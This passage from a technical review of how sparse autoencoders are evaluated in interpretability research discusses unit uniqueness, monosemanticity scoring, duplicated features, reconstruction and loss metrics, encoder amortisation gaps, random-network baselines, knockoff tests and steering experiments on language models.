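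The uniqueness condition doesn't specify how broad a unit should be. It can hold as easily for a dictionary whose units each cover a few districts as for one with a single unit for all districts. A narrow unit can also be highly monosemantic, since all ten of its sampled inputs may well be districts. But a researcher who labels it "district" may be misled if they treat its inactivity as evidence that an input isn't about a district. Hu and colleagues point out a similar problem for interventions, where changing one atom may affect only part of the concept a researcher wants to change.

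### Measuring duplicates and mixed meanings separately

Zhang and Wang argue that features and concepts should ideally correspond one to one. A feature with two meanings breaks this correspondence, and so do two features with the same meaning. They treat these as separate faults, and an SAE can have either without the other. They also want every concept to have a feature, no feature to go unused, and only a few features to be active on each input.

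Zhang and Wang argue that an average over all features can hide both faults, because a few features account for much of the activation. In a typical SAE with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often produce about 8% of the total activation on an input. They therefore rank features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation, and report results for each quarter of the ranking.

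The clarity of a feature's meaning is measured in two steps. First, a language model writes an explanation of the feature from inputs that activate it strongly. Then a judge model receives the explanation and three new inputs, with low, medium and high activation, and has to put them in order. The score is how often the judge gets the order exactly right, and guessing would give 17%. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but the explanation mentions only Socrates, the judge will tend to fail when the strongest input is about Los Angeles. A test that checks only whether the feature fires on randomly chosen text might never include such an input.

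Zhang and Wang applied this to more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but they found it in 65% of the SAEs, and it remained when they compared features that fired about equally often. For two of the seven SAE designs, including JumpReLU, the difference was not statistically significant.

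To measure duplication, Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature. In about 21% of the pairs, the two features fired at largely separate positions, like the pair for "the" and possessives, so these duplicates would be hard to find from responses alone. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, because one direction is divided among features that respond in different contexts.

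A high q\* doesn't rule out duplicates either. Suppose we copy every unit in a dictionary of 65,536 and split each original's inputs evenly between it and its copy, so that K stays the same. Then no non-zero vector has a unique decomposition. But each unit has only one exact copy among the 131,071 other units, so q\* would hardly change.

Dominant features therefore have more near-duplicates and slightly less clear meanings, as we would expect if duplicated features tended to have mixed meanings. But this comparison is between groups, so the duplicated features may not be the unclear ones. A more direct test could compare how clear the meanings are for features with and without a near-duplicate within the same quarter.

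### How to test the link properly

The fairest comparison is between units of the same dictionary, because they share K, width and training data. For each unit, the tester takes some inputs that activate it, removes the unit from the dictionary, and uses a sparse solver to rebuild the activation vectors from the remaining units, with the same limit on how many may be active. If the error doesn't increase, other units can replace the one removed. The tester can then compare the monosemanticity of replaceable units with that of non-replaceable units that fire about as often.

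Recording what the replacements mean is also useful, because the ambiguity is harmless if they mean the same thing as the original. If they mean something different, the vector can be read in two conflicting ways, which is the case the weaker claim is about. Solvers can miss alternatives, so some units that seem irreplaceable may not be.

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the test would need about 560 units per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the average score at the usual 5% significance level. Hu and colleagues scored up to 2,250 units in total, so this is feasible if the tester concentrates on one or two dictionaries. Every unit should have at least ten activating inputs, each from a different document or image.

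To test q\* itself, the tester can train several TopK SAEs with the same K and width, and vary only how strongly training penalises high cosines between units that are active together. Nelson and colleagues used such a penalty in their iSAE. Differences in q\* would then come from the directions alone. Firing rates might still change, so the tester should match units on those too.

The judges should see units from all groups in random order, without knowing the design, the q\* or the firing rate, and people should finish their corrections before anyone reveals the groups. The tester should also mix in fake units. Sets of ten random inputs would measure the chance level, and sets that combine the inputs of two unrelated units would test whether the judges notice mixed meanings.

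The full set of PCA directions would be a useful control because it has a q\* of 1, like any full set of directions at right angles to each other, but nearly all of its directions are active on every input. If these directions had a low monosemanticity score, that would show that q\* stops predicting monosemanticity when the units are not sparse. It would not contradict Hu and colleagues, who don't claim that uniqueness is sufficient.

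## Whether uniqueness shows that the units are the model's own

Units can reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly and without ambiguity even if the rest of the network does not use them. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and everything after it depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. A dictionary of the directions (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2 decomposes every activation vector in exactly one way, because the two directions are at right angles. But the output does not depend on how active the (1,−1) unit is, even though that unit is uniquely identified and perfect reconstruction requires it.

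The original axes, d₁ and d₂, reconstruct the same vectors just as uniquely, and both of their units affect the output. Uniqueness is relative to a dictionary, so we can't use it to decide which of the two dictionaries describes the network better. We need to know what the later layers do, which neither R² nor q\* measures.

Dividing the output among the units doesn't help either. If an output is a weighted sum w·x of the activations, then for any dictionary that reconstructs x exactly (with the offset b set to zero),

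w·x = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

The output therefore splits neatly into one contribution per unit, whichever dictionary the analyst chose.

### What reconstruction leaves out

R² weights each direction by how much the activation vectors vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the output depends on it. In the example, suppose 99.9% of the variance is along (1,−1) and 0.1% is along (1,1). A dictionary with only the (1,−1) unit has an R² of 0.999 but loses everything that affects the output. The (1,1) unit alone would preserve the output, with an R² of only 0.001. Hu and colleagues' atoms could therefore omit something important to the output despite their high R².

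Milder omissions occur in trained SAEs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied a task in which two properties of the text affected the model's answer. Their SAEs tended to learn only the property with the larger effect on the activation vector, even when the difference was slight.

Reconstruction can also be fairly good when most of the units are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

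The usual check on reconstruction is to run the model with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals and measure its loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss with reconstructed activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations. A share of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm. However, replacing a whole layer with zeros can do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the three losses were 3.0, 3.45 and 12, the share recovered would be 95%, but the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token would have fallen by 36%. It is better to report all three losses.

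Nelson and colleagues ran this check on their four kinds of SAE for Pythia-160M. The loss was 3.91 with the multistep encoder, 3.97 with ordinary TopK, and 4.00 with each of the other two. The gap between the best and the worst corresponds to a difference of about 10% in the probability of the correct token. These losses rank the SAEs, but only a comparison with the intact model would show how much damage each one does.

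The SAE with the lowest loss was the least stable between training runs, and the one with the highest loss was the most stable. Four SAEs on one layer are too few to establish a general trade-off, but a tester can't use stability as a substitute for measuring the loss.

The loss check is also limited because it tests only the sum of the units. Any full set of directions at right angles to each other, even one drawn at random, reconstructs every activation vector exactly, so the loss doesn't change.

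### When the encoder misses the unique code

Researchers who study what the network does with a unit usually rely on the encoder to determine when the unit is active. But the encoder may return the wrong code even when a unique sparse code exists. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. They prove that a one-layer encoder always has this gap if there are more units than dimensions and at least two units can be active at once.

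The proof relies on the same shortage of dimensions that rules out an exact round trip. It also applies to JumpReLU and to Hu and colleagues' BiJumpReLU, because a threshold removes some scores but doesn't correct the ones it keeps.

O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem applies only to an encoder that has to recover every possible sparse code exactly. It is compatible with earlier theorems, which guarantee that a one-layer encoder succeeds with high probability on typical data if its weights start close to the true dictionary. An encoder could also choose the right units but get their strengths slightly wrong, which would rarely matter for interpretation.

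In their experiments, though, the gap was large enough to matter. With 16 units in eight dimensions and three active at a time, they trained encoders directly on the true codes. The correlation with the true strengths was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons than for the one-layer encoder. When the dictionary was unknown too, sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, scored more than 10% higher than the SAE.

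A more powerful encoder may not be enough to close the gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the encoder also has to be trained well enough to return the best code, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that their multistep version is not.

According to O'Neill and colleagues, researchers such as Bricken and colleagues prefer simple encoders because a more powerful one might find features that the network itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this preference too restrictive because a layer's activation vectors result from many rounds of computation. They also found that units were easier to explain when the encoder had a hidden layer. On GPT-2 Small, a language model could predict when such units would fire with a median F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for units from an ordinary SAE.

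Neither argument fully answers the worry. A vector can take many layers to compute and still be hard for the next layer to read, and the network may not use a unit that people find easy to explain. Like a one-layer encoder, a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a nonlinear function. If only an iterative solver can recover a unit's strength, no single neuron can read it accurately, although several layers together might. Closing the encoder gap would improve the description of the activation vector, but it could therefore add distinctions that the network never makes.

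### Random networks and random directions

A uniqueness score is easier to interpret alongside the score of an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they randomly redrew each weight matrix but kept its mean and variance. As a further control, they ran the trained models on inputs that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that words had no consistent identity.

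The researchers sampled 100 units from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation for each unit, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the unit. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent words scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage.

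Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may largely preserve sparse structure already present in text. This would also explain why units in their random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while units in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The SAEs may therefore have described the random networks accurately but mostly recovered the words of the input.

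A tester could apply the same control to uniqueness by training an SAE of the same width and K on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the q\* of the two SAEs. If the scores are close, the original score is little evidence of what the network learned. The scores may well be close for TopK SAEs, whose q\* in Gemma-2-2B was only slightly above that of random directions. The loss check would not help here, because a random network predicts badly whether or not its activations are reconstructed.

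Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 units on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first fixed the decoder directions at random values. The second let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third fixed the encoder weights at random values.

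They also ran a causal editing test. For example, they transferred the values of some units from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others alone.

| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
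| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The variance figures are for JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active units. The editing scores are for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest scores across a batch of inputs, with 160 or more active units.)

The SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values were also almost as easy to explain as the fully trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard metrics don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

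However, training can still turn each of these near-random directions a good way towards something useful, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that start. Reconstruction and editing were both clearly worse when the directions were fixed at random, so learning the directions does matter. But a tester who saw an editing score of 0.6 without the near-random baseline might take it as strong evidence that the units were the model's own.

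### Comparing units with a known task

Researchers who look through thousands of units for ones related to a task will find some that seem related purely by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, which are fake units that imitate the real ones:

1. For each real unit, generate a column of fake activations. The fake columns have the same correlations with each other as the real ones do, but add no information about the labels.
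2. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the real and fake columns together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Subtract the size of each fake unit's weight from the size of the real unit's weight, and call the difference W. If a unit is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. Keep the units with W of at least t. The number of units with W at or below −t estimates how many of those kept are false discoveries, so choose the smallest t that keeps this share within the limit.

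Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active units of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. At a false discovery limit of 10%, 129 units passed. The threshold t was 0.158, so at most 11 units had a W of −0.158 or below.

Units that fail the test could still be real, though Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. A unit for film titles or past tenses, for example, might have no bearing on whether a review is positive. Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses a unit, because the test compares activations with labels without changing anything in the network. The false discovery guarantee depends on imitating the real activations accurately, but Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which poorly matches activations that are never negative and often exactly zero.

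The test is still useful alongside a uniqueness score because of how it treats duplicates. If two units carry the same information about the labels, neither adds anything once the classifier has the other, so both may fail. A tester should therefore check whether a promising unit that fails has a near-copy before dismissing it.

Makelov and colleagues used a task for which researchers already knew much of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small reads a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved (attention heads move information between words). The relevant properties of a prompt are the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order in which the names first appear. Makelov and colleagues used labelled prompts to compute a direction for each value of these properties, then compared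 SAEs with this supervised dictionary of directions.

They measured performance by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, and ran several tests:

- **Sufficiency:** replace the activations with their reconstructions. The model should perform as well as before.
- **Necessity:** keep only the part of each activation vector that the reconstruction misses, and add the average reconstruction. Performance should fall as far as it does when every activation vector is replaced with the average one.
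- **Control:** change a property, such as the recipient's name, by removing a few active units and adding a few from a prompt with the other name. The effect should match that of swapping in the other prompt's whole activation vector.
- **Interpretability:** find the property that best predicts when each unit is active, and score the match with F1.

The supervised dictionary did well on all of these. The SAEs' units were also interpretable, but they were worse for controlling the model's answers. Changing a property required editing fewer units in SAEs trained on prompts from the task than in SAEs trained on general text. The task SAEs tended to split a property with two values into many units, which often had no clear meaning.

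The necessity test catches cases where the reconstruction error contains a second copy of the relevant information. The loss check would miss these, because the model may perform well on the reconstructions even though it could have used the error instead. The control test is fairer to SAEs than it may seem, because it chooses units separately for each prompt and doesn't require any unit to match a human label.

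The main limitation is that the tester has to know the relevant properties in advance. The supervised dictionary shows that good control was possible on this task, but no such benchmark exists for most of what a language model does.

### Changing one unit at a time

Steering tests a single unit more directly. The tester adds a multiple of the unit's direction to the activation vector while the model generates text, then checks whether the text changes to match the unit's label. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* to test whether SAEs with more interpretable units give better control of the model.

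They trained 90 SAEs of about 16,000 units each on three language models, covering five designs and six sparsity levels. To measure interpretability, a language model described units and predicted which texts would activate them. To measure steering, they steered with 100 units per SAE and had a language model rate whether the resulting text contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a unit that fails on any of them scores badly.

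The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active units, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs, but interpretability seems to be a better guide to steering when few units are active.

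Wang and colleagues then looked for the most influential units by amplifying one unit at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Most units changed it very little. Choosing units that changed it a lot improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero. As they describe the procedure, this correlation uses each SAE's gain from selection, so it may partly reflect that SAEs that already steered well had less room to improve.

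Even successful steering shows only that later layers respond to a direction. A large enough push in a random direction would also change the output, so the tester should compare the result with pushes of the same length in random directions. Removing a unit's contribution on inputs where the unit is naturally active also helps, because this keeps the network closer to what it normally does. But the tester then has to know how active the unit was, which depends on the decomposition.

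### Whether uniqueness has to come first

Defenders of uniqueness tests can reply that researchers must know which unit is active before they can test what it does. Hu and colleagues argue that it should be possible to detect or manipulate each unit without interfering with the others. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for research into a model's true mechanism, because two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be right.

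The reply is convincing for experiments that remove a unit. In the example with French and legal text, "remove the French unit" is ambiguous as long as (1,1) has two readings. If the tester subtracts d₁ anyway and the output changes, this shows that the direction matters, but not that the French unit was active.

But many causal tests don't depend on a unique decomposition. Steering adds a direction to the activation vector regardless of which units were active before. Makelov and colleagues' control test changes whichever units produce the desired edit, and the result is informative even if another set would have worked. We can therefore test whether the network responds to a direction without uniqueness, though we need uniqueness to attribute an effect to a particular active unit.

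A unique decomposition doesn't guarantee that units act independently. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which fires on (1,1) but not on (1,0) or (0,1). With d₁ and d₂ as the dictionary, the decomposition of (1,1) is unique. But removing either unit lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to twice the actual output. To learn how the network uses these units, the tester has to remove each one separately and then both together.

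Nelson and colleagues' point about conflicting mechanisms also needs a qualification, because two dictionaries can describe the same mechanism in different coordinates. When the output depends only on x₁ + x₂, the original axes and the rotated directions both describe it correctly. The rotated dictionary is simpler because one unit accounts for the whole effect.

Causal tests can help choose between dictionaries that are equally unique. For example, a tester could measure how many units must change in each of two dictionaries with similar q\* and R² to produce the same change in the model's output. A dictionary of random directions with the same width and K would be the baseline. If one dictionary consistently needed far fewer changes than the other and the baseline across several tasks, that would be good evidence that its units are closer to the ones the network uses.
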